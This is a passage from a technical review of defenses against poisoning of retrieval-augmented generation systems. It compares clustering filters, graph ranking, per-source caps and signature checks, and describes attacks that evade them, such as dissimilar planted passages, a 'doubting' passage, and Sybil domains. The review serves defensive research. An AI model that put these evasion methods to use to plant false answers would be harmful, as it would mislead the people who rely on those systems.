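In the first pool, deletion removes all of the attacker's passages, which collapsing can't do. In the second, it removes every correct passage and leaves both false ones, which is worse than having no defense. In the third, which resembles the Macungie search, both operations lose the correct answer, but only collapsing gives the model a false one.

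The two operations can also interfere with each other. If an attacker plants five exact copies of one false passage, GuardRAG's first stage reduces them to one, which survives because it can't form a cluster of three. Without the first stage, the five copies would have formed a very tight cluster, and the third stage would probably have deleted them all. An attacker could plant two different stories, each copied several times, and end up with two surviving passages. The researchers didn't test attacks that use copied passages.

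Li, Guo and Xu show more clearly how deletion can reduce accuracy. Their method, CoordGuard, discards the whole suspicious cluster, which lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on unpoisoned searches of Natural Questions. In 80% of the cases where it lowered accuracy, the deleted group contained the only passages that supported the answer. Near-duplicates accounted for just 1% of these cases, so collapsing copies beforehand would hardly have reduced the loss. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

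CoordGuard is good at choosing which passages to delete. Randomly deleting the same number of passages for each question left attack success at 47%, compared with 14% for CoordGuard. But stopping the false answer often failed to restore the correct one. Among questions where the attack had succeeded without a defense, the model answered 21% correctly after deletion and gave a different wrong answer to 61%.

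Refilling the empty slots from further down the search results raised the share of correct answers to 40% and slightly reduced attack success. The researchers' attack setup left no poison in those deeper results, but a real attacker's passages might appear there too.

### What each stage contributes

The *GuardRAG* researchers tested parts of the method on HotpotQA, with Llama-2-13B as the answering model and three poisoned passages per question.

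| Version | Passages retrieved | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 5 | 76% | 22% |
| No defense | 10 | 74% | 26% |
| Clustering and deletion | 5 | 8% | 60% |
| Full GuardRAG | 10 | 3% | 86% |

Clustering and deletion account for most of the drop in attack success. Retrieving more passages does little by itself, but it greatly improves accuracy when combined with these steps. Deleting three poisoned passages from five leaves two to answer from, while deleting them from ten leaves seven.

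The last row adds both the five extra passages and the removal of near-duplicates. No version has only one of these changes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing duplicates. That effect was probably small, because few of these poisoned passages reach a similarity of 0.98 and the later stages would have deleted them anyway.

The gap between 8% and 3% is also small, since the main experiments used 100 questions from each collection. The 3% may be close to the lowest possible, because a response can contain the false answer even without poison. In another test on HotpotQA, GPT-4o's responses still contained the false answer for 8% of questions after GuardRAG had removed every poisoned passage.

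With GuardRAG in place, black-box PoisonedRAG with five poisoned passages per question had an average success rate across six models of 4% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8% on MS-MARCO. Without a defense, Llama-2-13B gave the false answer 77% to 87% of the time. White-box PoisonedRAG was the most successful attack against GuardRAG, reaching 16% on MS-MARCO. Its passages are less similar to each other than the black-box ones, and GuardRAG removed only 87% of them on that dataset.

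### Smaller groups and attackers who know the defense

To test an attacker who tries to avoid forming one cluster, the researchers split five poisoned passages into groups of three and two, with different content in each group. Attack success fell from 76% without a defense to 6% with GuardRAG.

The two groups of passages seem not to have formed separate clusters, so this result is not strong evidence against splitting them. GuardRAG deletes only one cluster per question. If the groups had formed separate clusters, it could have removed at most three of the five passages, or 60%. It removed 99%, so the groups must have ended up in the same cluster almost every time. A better-separated split could leave at least two passages in place.

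A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate passages for each question and used feedback from the defense to choose five that were spread out but still easy to retrieve. GuardRAG removed 72% of these passages and reduced attack success from 77% without a defense to 23%. Accuracy was 64%, compared with 88% in the test with two groups. Choosing from 15 finished passages is a fairly limited search, so an attacker who also rewrote the passages after each round of feedback might do better.

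An attacker could more simply keep each group of passages below the minimum cluster size. If five passages form separate clusters of two, two and one, GuardRAG deletes none of them because each cluster is too small. The attacker could also plant only one or two passages, which was often enough for the attack to succeed in the PaLM 2 experiment.

The minimum size can also cause the defense to delete honest passages. When the attacker's groups are too small to delete, any cluster of three or more is likely to consist mostly of honest passages, as in the second row of the table of invented pools. This happens whenever several honest passages agree closely enough, even if the attacker does nothing to cause it. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when few poisoned passages are retrieved, but their main results cover only three and five poisoned passages.

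Lowering the minimum to two would help against pairs. CoordGuard uses a minimum of two. Li, Guo and Xu included CoordGuard in their experiment that varied only the number of poisoned passages.

| Poisoned passages the model would read | No defense | CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 7% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% |

CoordGuard was weakest against a single poisoned passage, which has no other poisoned passage to be grouped with. It still helped there, probably because the poisoned passage was sometimes grouped with legitimate ones and deleted with them. With the lower minimum, however, CoordGuard deleted passages for 90% of unpoisoned questions and removed about half of the five retrieved passages on average. An operator can make it act only on unusually high scores, which preserves more accuracy but lets more attacks through.

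### When honest passages agree

In three tests without poisoned documents, *GuardRAG* shows how its defense treats legitimate passages that agree. The first test used ordinary search results, the second added near-identical copies of correct passages, and the third added paraphrases of those passages.

| Search results | Accuracy | Honest passages removed | Removed as near-duplicates, per question | Removed with a cluster, per question |
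|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% | 0 | 3.56 |

Near-copies of honest passages did no measurable harm in that test. GuardRAG removed more than a quarter of the honest passages, but most of those were copies of passages it kept. The first stage also shrank the groups of copies before the third stage could delete them, which helped honest passages here but could also help an attacker who uses copied passages.

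None of the paraphrases was similar enough for the first stage to remove. They reached the clustering stage as separate passages that agreed closely, as poisoned variants also do. GuardRAG deleted an average of 3.56 passages per question, and accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. The total share of passages removed rose by only about eight points from the second test to the third. That share is a poor guide to the damage because removing the last copy of a fact does much more harm than removing a spare one.

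The paraphrases are also the kind of agreement that best protects a system. For a question about a well-covered event, the system may retrieve several reports of the same facts in different words. GuardRAG would be most likely to delete good evidence on these questions, which would otherwise be harder for an attacker to poison.

GuardRAG does better on ordinary questions. Every deleted cluster contains at least three passages, so an average of 0.80 deleted passages per question means that GuardRAG deleted a cluster for at most 27% of questions. The researchers don't report the same system's accuracy without GuardRAG in these three tests, so the 90% figure doesn't show whether those deletions reduced accuracy.

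### TrustRAG and RAGDefender also distrust agreement

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) always divides the retrieved passages into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each passage to the nearer of two centers and adjusts the centers until the assignments stop changing. The filter removes passages from a cluster if they are too similar to each other, but a second check spares the cluster if its passages share few words in the same order. On unpoisoned searches of Natural Questions, using the same embedding model, the filter kept 85% of passages with this second check and 53% without it.

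The answering model then writes a short note about the question from memory. It compares the note with the remaining passages, discards what seems irrelevant or inconsistent, and chooses which source to rely on. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions for black-box PoisonedRAG without the prepended question, with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model.

| Poisoned passages planted | No defense | Clustering only | Both stages |
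|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well once there are two poisoned passages to compare, but it offers little protection against one. The second stage handles that case, which GuardRAG does not. However, the model could answer 70% of these questions correctly without reading any documents, so its memory was an unusually good check. The model would know much less about a company's internal files or yesterday's news.

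TrustRAG assumes that poisoned passages are more alike than benign ones and that the model has learned enough to catch what the filter misses. The first assumption fails when benign passages closely agree, and Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG discarded entire sets of them in such cases. The second fails on subjects the model hasn't learned.

RAGDefender, presented by Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then chooses which ones to remove, both without querying the model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the results into two clusters and picks out five prominent words. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of those words, the estimate, N, is the size of the larger cluster. Otherwise, N is the size of the smaller one.

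The software then lists the most similar pairs of passages, taking as many pairs as N passages can form. It scores each passage by how many of these pairs include it and how similar the passages in each pair are, then removes the N passages with the highest scores. Because neither cluster is empty, this version always removes at least one passage, even without an attack.

With 20 poisoned passages and five honest ones per question on Natural Questions, RAGDefender reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o to 3%. Only one of the five honest passages contained the answer, so they were unlikely to resemble one another. The honest passages on MS-MARCO also differed from one another, with an average similarity of 0.309, compared with 0.976 for the poisoned ones.

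Such a wide gap makes the poisoned passages easy to find. It also explains how a method that always removes something could keep the correct passage 97% of the time on Natural Questions. These tests don't include the harder case, in which several clean passages give the same answer. RAGDefender treats the most similar passages as poisoned, so it could remove clean passages first if they closely agree.

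Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to make their passages less alike. On MS-MARCO, with twice as many poisoned passages as honest ones, attacks using these less similar passages succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% without a defense. Attacks that reworded the passages with different sentence structures succeeded 8% of the time. *Divide and Doubt* later tested TrustRAG and RAGDefender against sets of passages planned to be dissimilar.

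### GRADA rewards agreement instead

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the opposite assumption. A poisoned passage closely matches the question but may have little in common with honest passages, while the honest ones resemble each other. GRADA retrieves ten passages and links them in a graph. In its most effective version, the strength of the link between passages i and j is

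w = max(sim(i, j) − α[sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

Here q is the question, and α, which the researchers set to 0.4, controls the penalty for resembling it. An algorithm based on PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, then passes scores along the links. Passages with strong links to other well-connected passages score higher, and the top five go to the model. GRADA and GuardRAG both treat a very close match to the question as suspicious, but GRADA ranks passages higher when they match one another, while GuardRAG treats those matches as suspicious too.

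Most of the GRADA experiments use only one poisoned passage, because the researchers assume that a clustering step has already merged any repeats. In this situation, GuardRAG has no poisoned cluster to delete. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, GRADA lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 56% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA.

Rewarding agreement hurts accuracy when a question needs facts from passages about different things. On unpoisoned HotpotQA questions, GRADA reduced accuracy from 64% to 50%. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, accuracy rose from 59% to 62%.

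GRADA also assumes that poisoned passages are a minority. On Natural Questions, when five of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned, it filtered out only 38% of the poisoned ones. Merging repeats beforehand would help if it reliably left the attacker with one passage, but near-duplicate filters often leave several reworded variants, which can then support one another in the graph.

A moderate number of variants doesn't necessarily defeat the method. When Li, Guo and Xu reran GRADA against three coordinated passages on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 25% of the time when the ranking used only links between passages, and 35% when it gave full weight to relevance to the question. In the same comparison, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against CoordGuard.

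A single poisoned passage could still be a problem if it closely resembles the honest evidence. An altered genuine document, like those in MIRAGE, may have strong links to the honest passages that GRADA is supposed to promote. GuardRAG could delete such a passage if it joined a cluster of three or more, but it would also delete the honest passages in that cluster.

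## Divide and Doubt, an attack built from dissimilar passages

GuardRAG, TrustRAG and RAGDefender all depend on poisoned passages resembling one another more than clean passages do. PoisonedRAG's passages are often alike because a language model writes each from the same question and false answer. *Divide and Doubt*, a paper from September 2026, describes an attacker who plans the passages as a set, so that they agree on the false answer but have little else in common.

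### Two ideas

The first idea, "divide", is to write passages that support the same false answer but read like different kinds of document, give different reasons for it and share few phrases. Paraphrasing one story five times would change only the wording, so the embeddings of the five versions would probably stay close together. Each passage also has to support the false answer on its own.

The second idea, "doubt", is to have one of the passages point out a weakness in the evidence for the correct answer, such as an uncertain source, and report that a later check supports the false answer instead. This gives the model a reason to discount any correct passage it also reads.

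The variation makes the passages' embeddings less similar. With Contriever, the embedding model also used for retrieval, pairs of the new attack's passages for the same HotpotQA question have an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.90 for PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.85.

The researchers designed the attack with clustering defenses in mind, so it is adaptive, but in a fairly limited way. They finalized all the passages before running any defense and did not revise them after seeing what a filter removed. An attacker who could test passages against a copy of the defense might do better.

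### Results against eight defenses

The experiment tests three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The attacker plants five passages per question, and the retriever returns five. PoisonedRAG attacks the same questions with the same false answers, and the same language model writes its passages. An attack succeeds only if the output contains the false answer and leaves out the correct one.

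Several of the defenses don't filter passages by their similarity to one another, as a diversity rule does. InstructRAG teaches the model to reason about which passages are useful. Astute RAG compares the passages with information from the model's training, and ReliabilityRAG looks for a set of passages that don't contradict one another. RAGuard, from Cheng and colleagues, removes passages that are hard for a language model to predict or unusually close to the question. The table gives the average ASR over the three models when the attacker has no access to the retriever.

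| Defense | HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA, new attack | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% | 76% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% | 58% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 63% | 32% | 38% |
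| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% | 82% | 83% |

Without a defense, the two attacks do about equally well, so the new passages aren't noticeably more persuasive, but they are better at getting past filters. On HotpotQA, the new attack raises ASR from 2.33% to 29.00% against TrustRAG and from 2.33% to 26.33% against SeCon-RAG. When the attacker can use the retriever's parameters, the new attack reaches 36% and 38%.

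The largest gain, against RAGuard on HotpotQA, probably comes from making the passages less similar to the question rather than to each other. PoisonedRAG copies the exact question into every passage, which makes the passages suspiciously similar to it. The new attack varies that part of the text too. It beats PoisonedRAG by an average of 14 percentage points on HotpotQA, but RAGuard alone accounts for 6 of those points, so the average overstates what dissimilarity between passages contributes.

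*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that removes a document from the collection only if two filters flag it. One filter detects documents packed tightly together in embedding space. The other uses a language model to compare the names and relationships in the document with those in a few verified ones. After retrieval, the answering model checks each passage against the question, the other passages and its own memory. In the paper's tests, with as many poisoned passages as retrieval slots, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 2% to 11% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the model. Requiring both filters to agree protects legitimate documents, but it also lets an attacker pass the whole first stage by evading only the clustering filter.

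TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG have similar results partly because *Divide and Doubt* uses the same clustering filter in its versions of both, so the two rows are closer to one finding than to two independent ones.

Zhou and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this problem when they generated PoisonedRAG's passages from more varied prompts. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG's filter removed nearly all of the ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, but it cut the varied ones only from 88% to 50% of the retrieved passages. Against the full defense, the varied passages succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 4% for the ordinary ones. On Natural Questions, the varied passages made up only 29% of the retrieved passages even before filtering. Zhou and colleagues concluded that an attacker would struggle to make passages both varied and effective. The new attack comes closer, since the retriever returned 98.4% of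 its passages on HotpotQA.

### How much the limits on shared wording matter

The researchers also rebuilt the attack without its limits on shared wording and tested both versions with Qwen2.5-7B. Without the limits, 42.9% of the retrieved poisoned passages got through the clustering filter, and the attack succeeded an average of 26.5% of the time against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG. With the limits, 90.5% got through and the attack succeeded 43.6% of the time. Both versions succeeded 93% to 95% of the time when there was no defense, so the limits helped the attacker only by getting more poisoned passages through the filter.

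This comparison isolates the effect of shared wording, because both versions still vary the style and argument and include the doubting passage. Without the limits, the ASR of 26.5% is still far above the 3% that PoisonedRAG averaged with the same model and defenses in the main experiment, so style and argument seem to matter a great deal too. The comparison with PoisonedRAG is rough, because the full attack averaged 33% in the main experiment and 44% in this one. Rebuilding the passages may be enough to move the result by ten points.

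Part of the effect comes from TrustRAG's exemption for clusters whose passages share few words in the same order, because the attack limits that kind of overlap. When the attack instead limited shared words regardless of order, survival fell to 65%. A defender could remove the exemption, but the filter would then discard many more honest passages.

Although more than 90% of the poisoned passages got past the clustering filter, the defense still cut the attack's success rate by more than half. The filter removed too few passages to explain most of that drop. Most of it probably came from the later stages, in which the model compares the passages with its memory.

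Earlier ablations support this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the clustering filter from TrustRAG, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 56% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 99% with no defense. On Natural Questions, the figures were 39% and 98%. Si and colleagues removed each stage of SeCon-RAG in turn. PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 8% to 25% without the filters and to 56% without the later consistency check.

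The questions are about facts in Wikipedia, which the models have largely seen in training. On subjects the models don't know, a varied set of passages might succeed much more often than 44% of the time, even against the same defenses.

### Why RAGDefender did so badly

Both attacks succeeded against RAGDefender on more than 80% of questions, whereas Kim and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 3% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. The main reason, at least on HotpotQA, is that the retrieved results contained almost no clean passages for RAGDefender to keep.

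The retriever had 500 slots, five for each of the 100 HotpotQA questions. It returned 492 of the 500 poisoned passages (98.4%), which left eight slots for other passages. At least 92 questions therefore had only poisoned passages.

All five passages were false, so RAGDefender could not have helped by removing some of them. In the mode for questions that need several passages, which the researchers used for HotpotQA, it flags a passage only if its median similarity to the others is above the midpoint for the whole list. At most two of five passages can be above the midpoint, so at least three false ones remain. The mode for simpler questions can remove up to four of the five, but it always leaves one.

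Kim and colleagues assume that the retriever returns at least one clean passage. Their Natural Questions tests always included five clean passages, no matter how many poisoned ones they added. Their defense failed too when poisoned passages far outnumbered clean ones. On HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ASR rose from 8% with equal numbers of each to 82% with 100 times as many poisoned passages.

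This explanation is weaker for Natural Questions, where the retriever returned about 73% of the new attack's passages, leaving more than one slot per question for other text. RAGDefender still lowered ASR only from 88% to 83%. Much of the other text may not have contained the answer, but the variety among the poisoned passages could also have made them harder to identify.

PoisonedRAG did just as well against RAGDefender, so these results are only weak evidence about whether dissimilar passages defeat that defense. A better test would retrieve 10 or 20 passages, so that RAGDefender had clean ones to keep. It might do reasonably well in that test, because it checks for shared keywords as well as similar embeddings. In Kim and colleagues' tests, attacks that replaced words with synonyms succeeded only 12% of the time. They suggest that poisoned passages have to keep certain key terms to stay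 relevant to the question. ReliabilityRAG would also need a longer list for a fair test, since it can't find a contradiction among five passages that all support the same false answer.

### What to expect from MMR and per-source caps

*Divide and Doubt* doesn't test MMR, a per-source cap, or a simple near-duplicate filter, but its similarity measurements give some idea of what the text-based rules would do.

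On HotpotQA, the two most similar passages in each Divide and Doubt set have an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for PoisonedRAG. A near-duplicate filter using the same embedding model and a threshold of 0.9 would often find a match among PoisonedRAG's passages, but probably not among Divide and Doubt's.

MMR would still penalize the new passages, though less heavily. Suppose λ is 0.7 and a correct passage has a similarity of 0.50 to the poisoned passages already picked. A PoisonedRAG passage with a similarity of 0.94 would then need a relevance lead of about 0.19 to take the next slot, while a new passage with a similarity of 0.77 would need only about 0.12. The paper doesn't report relevance scores, so it's unclear how often the attacker would have such a lead. MMR would also need a pool much larger than five, since the first five passages are nearly all poisoned.

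Taking slots away from the attacker might lower ASR less than you would hope. On HotpotQA, replacing Contriever with DPR, another embedding-based retriever, meant that only 52% of the poisoned passages were retrieved. The attacker's average fell from 4.9 slots to 2.6, but ASR without a defense fell only from 88% to 74%. Changing the retriever also changes which clean passages are retrieved, so this is only a rough guide to what a diversity rule would achieve.

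The experiments with fewer planted passages support the same conclusion. The table shows ASR averaged over both collections, all three models, both levels of retriever access, and systems with and without defenses.

| Passages planted per question | All support the false answer directly | One casts doubt instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

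Cutting the attacker from five passages to two lowers ASR by only 12 percentage points. Including a doubting passage raises ASR by about seven points at every attack size, and two passages that include one succeed slightly more often than three that don't. The doubting passage could be a particular problem for MMR. Its text serves a different purpose from the other poisoned passages, so MMR may treat it as a new point of view and select it alongside the correct passages it is meant to undermine.

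Using dissimilar passages also removes a risk of planting more of them. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's average ASR fell when the attacker planted two passages instead of one, presumably because a clustering filter can match two similar passages to each other. Divide and Doubt's average ASR rose with each added passage.

A per-source cap doesn't depend on the text of the passages, so writing in different styles doesn't help the attacker get around it. The paper doesn't assign its passages to sources, so its results can't show how many passages a cap would remove.

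### Spreading a weak claim over several documents

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) also plants five different documents per question, but makes each one weak. Most of a document is harmless background, and only about a fifth of the text favors the false answer. Some documents only hint at that answer, while one states it briefly. Each document is meant to look innocent to someone who inspects it alone.

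The experiment covers all 108 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, two answering models and three database arrangements. A regression estimates the average effect of each choice with the others held constant.

| Change | Effect on ASR, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Retrieve five documents instead of two | +7.6 |
| Add a second database that isn't poisoned | −8.4 |
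| Poison the second database as well | +11.0 |

Pereira and colleagues attribute the effect of k to weak signals adding up across documents. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised exposure by 14.1 points, and a single document may be enough to mislead the model, especially the one that states the false answer. They didn't vary the number of planted documents or test each document alone. Since k never went above five, the experiment also doesn't show whether a longer list would dilute the attack.

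Removing exact duplicates might eliminate much of the 8.4-point benefit of adding a second database. The second database is a copy of the first, so it gives the retriever extra copies of honest documents but no new evidence. Those copies seem to help by taking up slots that poisoned documents could otherwise fill, and a duplicate filter would delete them. The filter would also delete extra poisoned copies if the attacker planted identical documents in both databases. Adding a second database and poisoning both raises ASR by only 2.6 points overall, about what you would expect if copying everything leaves the balance between false and honest documents unchanged.

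Pereira and colleagues don't test a diversity rule, a duplicate filter or a source cap. A strict limit on slots would probably weaken their attack more than it would weaken the one in *Divide and Doubt*, where every passage can support the false answer alone. With one slot, their attacker might be left with a document that only hints at the false answer. They suggest filters for redundant documents as future work, but such a filter would have to recognize five documents as redundant even though they present the same topic and false conclusion in different ways.

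## Limits on the number of passages per source

A per-source cap counts only where a passage came from, so rewording doesn't get around it.

The software goes through the candidate pool from the most to the least relevant passage. For each passage, it checks how many it has already accepted from the same source. It accepts the passage if that count is below the cap and skips it otherwise. It stops when it has k passages or reaches the end of the pool.

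Suppose the software retrieves k = 10 passages, with a cap of two per site. An attacker publishes ten false passages on one site, and all of them rank above the honest ones. Without a cap, they fill the list. With the cap, the software keeps the first two, skips the other eight, and fills the remaining slots from other sites. This requires a pool of at least 18 passages. The eight honest passages must also come from at least four sites, because the cap applies to honest sites too. If the pool contains only three honest sites, the list ends at eight passages, two of them false.

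If the attacker spreads the same ten passages over five sites, the cap removes none of them. The table shows how many slots the attacker can take when k = 10, assuming that each site has enough passages and that the attacker's passages all outrank the honest ones.

| Sites the attacker controls | Cap of 1 | Cap of 2 | Cap of 3 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
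| 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If each site can supply at most c passages, an attacker needs k/c sites, rounded up, to fill a list of k passages. For a list of ten, lowering the cap from two to one raises the number of sites needed from five to ten. Even a cap of one lets in the attacker's best passage, which may be enough. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), at least one planted passage produced the false answer by itself in 91 of 92 successful attacks.

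### Google's limit of two

Web search offers a precedent. Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results* (2019) reported that one domain could hold four or five of Google's top ten results. On June 6, 2019, Google announced a limit of two listings per site, with exceptions when its systems determine that "it's especially relevant to do so for a particular search" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2019). Gizmodo's examples are searches for an article on a specific website and for something to buy from one retailer.

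Google's guide to its ranking systems still describes this limit and its exception. The limit's stated purpose is to keep one site from dominating the results, not to resist an attacker who owns several sites. Google has other systems for that, including spam detection and one that avoids giving too much credit to domains named after a particular search. Many RAG systems rank passages by similarity alone, so an operator who copies only the limit of two gets much less protection than Google does.

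### What counts as a source

*RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) defines a source as the party that supplied the content, rather than the address where it appeared. Two pages on one compromised domain therefore have the same source. Software often can't determine who supplied a page, so it has to use something easier to identify.

A cap per page is the weakest choice. It stops one long document from filling the list with its own chunks, but an attacker can publish more pages. Alpay and Sarioglu (2026), in *Latent Objective Induction and Diversity-Constrained Selection*, give the example of TripAdvisor, which creates a separate address for every listing, so five results with different addresses can all come from one publisher. They count by registered domain, the part of the address that someone buys, such as example.com.

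The owner of a domain can create any number of subdomains at no extra cost, so a cap should usually treat a domain and its subdomains as one site. Google generally does this, although 9to5Google (2019) quotes it as saying that it treats subdomains as separate sites when that seems relevant. An exception makes sense for blogging services that give each author a subdomain, because otherwise thousands of unrelated authors would share one cap.

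The same problem affects any platform where many people publish under one domain. In *The RAG Paradox* (2025), ChatGPT and Perplexity based answers on a LinkedIn profile and a Wikipedia entry that the researchers had created for an invented person. With a cap of two passages per domain, two fake LinkedIn profiles could fill both of LinkedIn's slots and keep out the genuine ones. To get more slots, the attacker would have to post on other platforms, which cost Liu and colleagues very little.

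A per-account limit gives each honest user of a platform a separate allowance, but an attacker can open more accounts. An operator can combine per-account and per-domain limits, for example by allowing one passage per account and two per domain. An attacker with many accounts on the same platform can then fill at most two slots from that platform.

A cap per publisher comes closest to Kapelinski and Kreutz's definition, but it is the hardest to apply. One company may run dozens of domains under different names. When five newspapers print the same agency report, they look like five sources even though one reporter wrote it.

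However the operator defines a source, the attacker must not be able to set the source identifier. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) assumes that the system attaches this identifier when it adds a document, and that the attacker controls only the content of documents from sources they own or have compromised. If the software instead reads the author's name from the file, the attacker can put a new name in each file.

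### Grouping in search databases

Several databases can cap the number of passages per source, but their methods can produce different results. Elastic's *Collapse search results* describes keeping only the top document for each value of a chosen field, such as the user, which amounts to a cap of one. Chroma's *Group By & Aggregation* describes a more flexible method that keeps the best few records from each group, combines them, sorts them by score and shortens the list. If the pool is large enough, this gives the same result as going down the ranked list and skipping passages from sources that have reached their cap.

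In Zilliz's hosted vector database, *Grouping Search* limits the number of groups instead of the number of passages. A request for five groups of two can return ten passages from at most five sources. The search leaves out a passage from a sixth source even if it is more relevant than the second passage from the first source. An optional setting makes the database try to return the full number from every group. In the sample output for that setting, the second passage from the top document probably wastes a slot, since it scores −0.49 while every other passage shown scores at least 0.19.

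The examples from Zilliz and Qdrant group passages by document identifier. An operator who copies them gets a cap per document, so ten planted documents count as ten sources. To cap by site or account, the operator has to store each passage's site or account with it.

Chroma puts all records without a label into one group. This limits an attacker who leaves the label blank, but a legitimate archive without labels would also have to share that group's few slots. According to Qdrant's reference manual, a record with several values in the grouping field can belong to several groups. If the field lists authors and the attacker can edit it, one planted document with ten invented authors could appear in ten groups.

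### The Sybil attack

The weakness of counting sources was known long before RAG. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), examined peer-to-peer networks, which store copies of a file or repeat a calculation on several strangers' computers so that no single computer can do much harm. This protection fails if one computer can pose as many, which Douceur calls a "Sybil attack". Lee and Kim borrowed the word "Sybil" for their groups of reworded passages, but their definition of a group doesn't specify which sites or accounts the passages come from, so it doesn't determine how many would get past a per-source cap.

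Douceur considers how a participant could detect forged identities without a central authority. One method is to make each identity do some work, such as solving a puzzle. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can still present ρ identities. If the identities are tested at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and present any number of identities.

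Another method lets accepted identities vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs q identities to vouch for it, a group of q attackers can get accepted and then vouch for as many false identities as they like. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

When the cap applies to web domains, the registration fee serves the same purpose as the puzzle. If a domain costs $10 a year, filling ten retrieval slots costs $50 with a cap of two passages per domain and $100 with a cap of one. That may discourage an attacker who wants to change thousands of unrelated answers, but not one who wants to change the answer to a single valuable question. Links between websites are a form of vouching, but attackers can link their own sites to one another.

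Attackers can also buy abandoned domains. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a study of two public image datasets that listed web addresses, some of them on expired domains. An attacker could have registered those domains for $60 and controlled 0.01% of each dataset. These datasets were for training, but a RAG system that fetches pages from a saved list of trusted addresses could have the same problem.

Douceur's argument also suggests that a cap should work well inside a company, where the IT department can give each employee one account and record which account uploaded each document. Someone who steals one account then can't get more passages into the results than the cap allows, however many documents they upload. The internet's naming system offers a weaker guarantee because it ensures only that two sites have different names, not that they have different owners.

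### Little direct evidence

No published experiment appears to test a per-source cap by itself against poisoned passages. Li and colleagues, who designed the CPA-RAG attack, acknowledge that it applies most directly to systems without strong source validation, but they mention source-aware selection only as something that more advanced systems may use.

The usual question sets are poorly suited to such a test. Natural Questions and HotpotQA take their passages from Wikipedia, so every honest passage comes from the same domain, and the result depends on how the researchers assign domains to the planted passages. Suppose k = 5, the cap is two per domain, and five planted passages rank first. If the researchers assign all five to one invented site, the model receives two false passages and two honest ones, but if they give each its own site, the model receives five false passages.

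Treating each Wikipedia article as a separate source doesn't properly test a per-source limit, because the researchers still have to decide how many articles the planted passages come from. A better test would collect pages from many real websites, keep their addresses, and give the attacker a fixed budget for domains and accounts.

Alpay and Sarioglu tested a cap of one page per domain, but without an attack. On 120 queries in four languages, the share of result pairs from the same domain fell from 42% to 5%. The average relevance rating from two human judges rose from 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5. Their new system also searched in several countries and languages, which could have made up for any relevance lost to the cap. A strict cap should have left no pairs from the same domain. The remaining 5% may be there because the system tries other addresses from the same search when a page takes too long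 to process.

### Checking where documents came from

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) presents a defense for government chatbots that verifies sources instead of counting them. It accepts only documents with valid digital signatures and multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a trust score, which is 1.0 for the U.S. Code, 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments. It also compares new documents with authoritative ones and flags those that cover the same topic but aren't nearly identical. This could catch an altered rule, but it might also flag a genuine amendment.

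The experiment used 500 passages from Natural Questions, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table shows attack success with no defense, with signatures alone and with the full defense.

| Attacker | No defense | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8% | 8% | 0% |
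| Insider who knows the defense | 11% | 11% | 0% |

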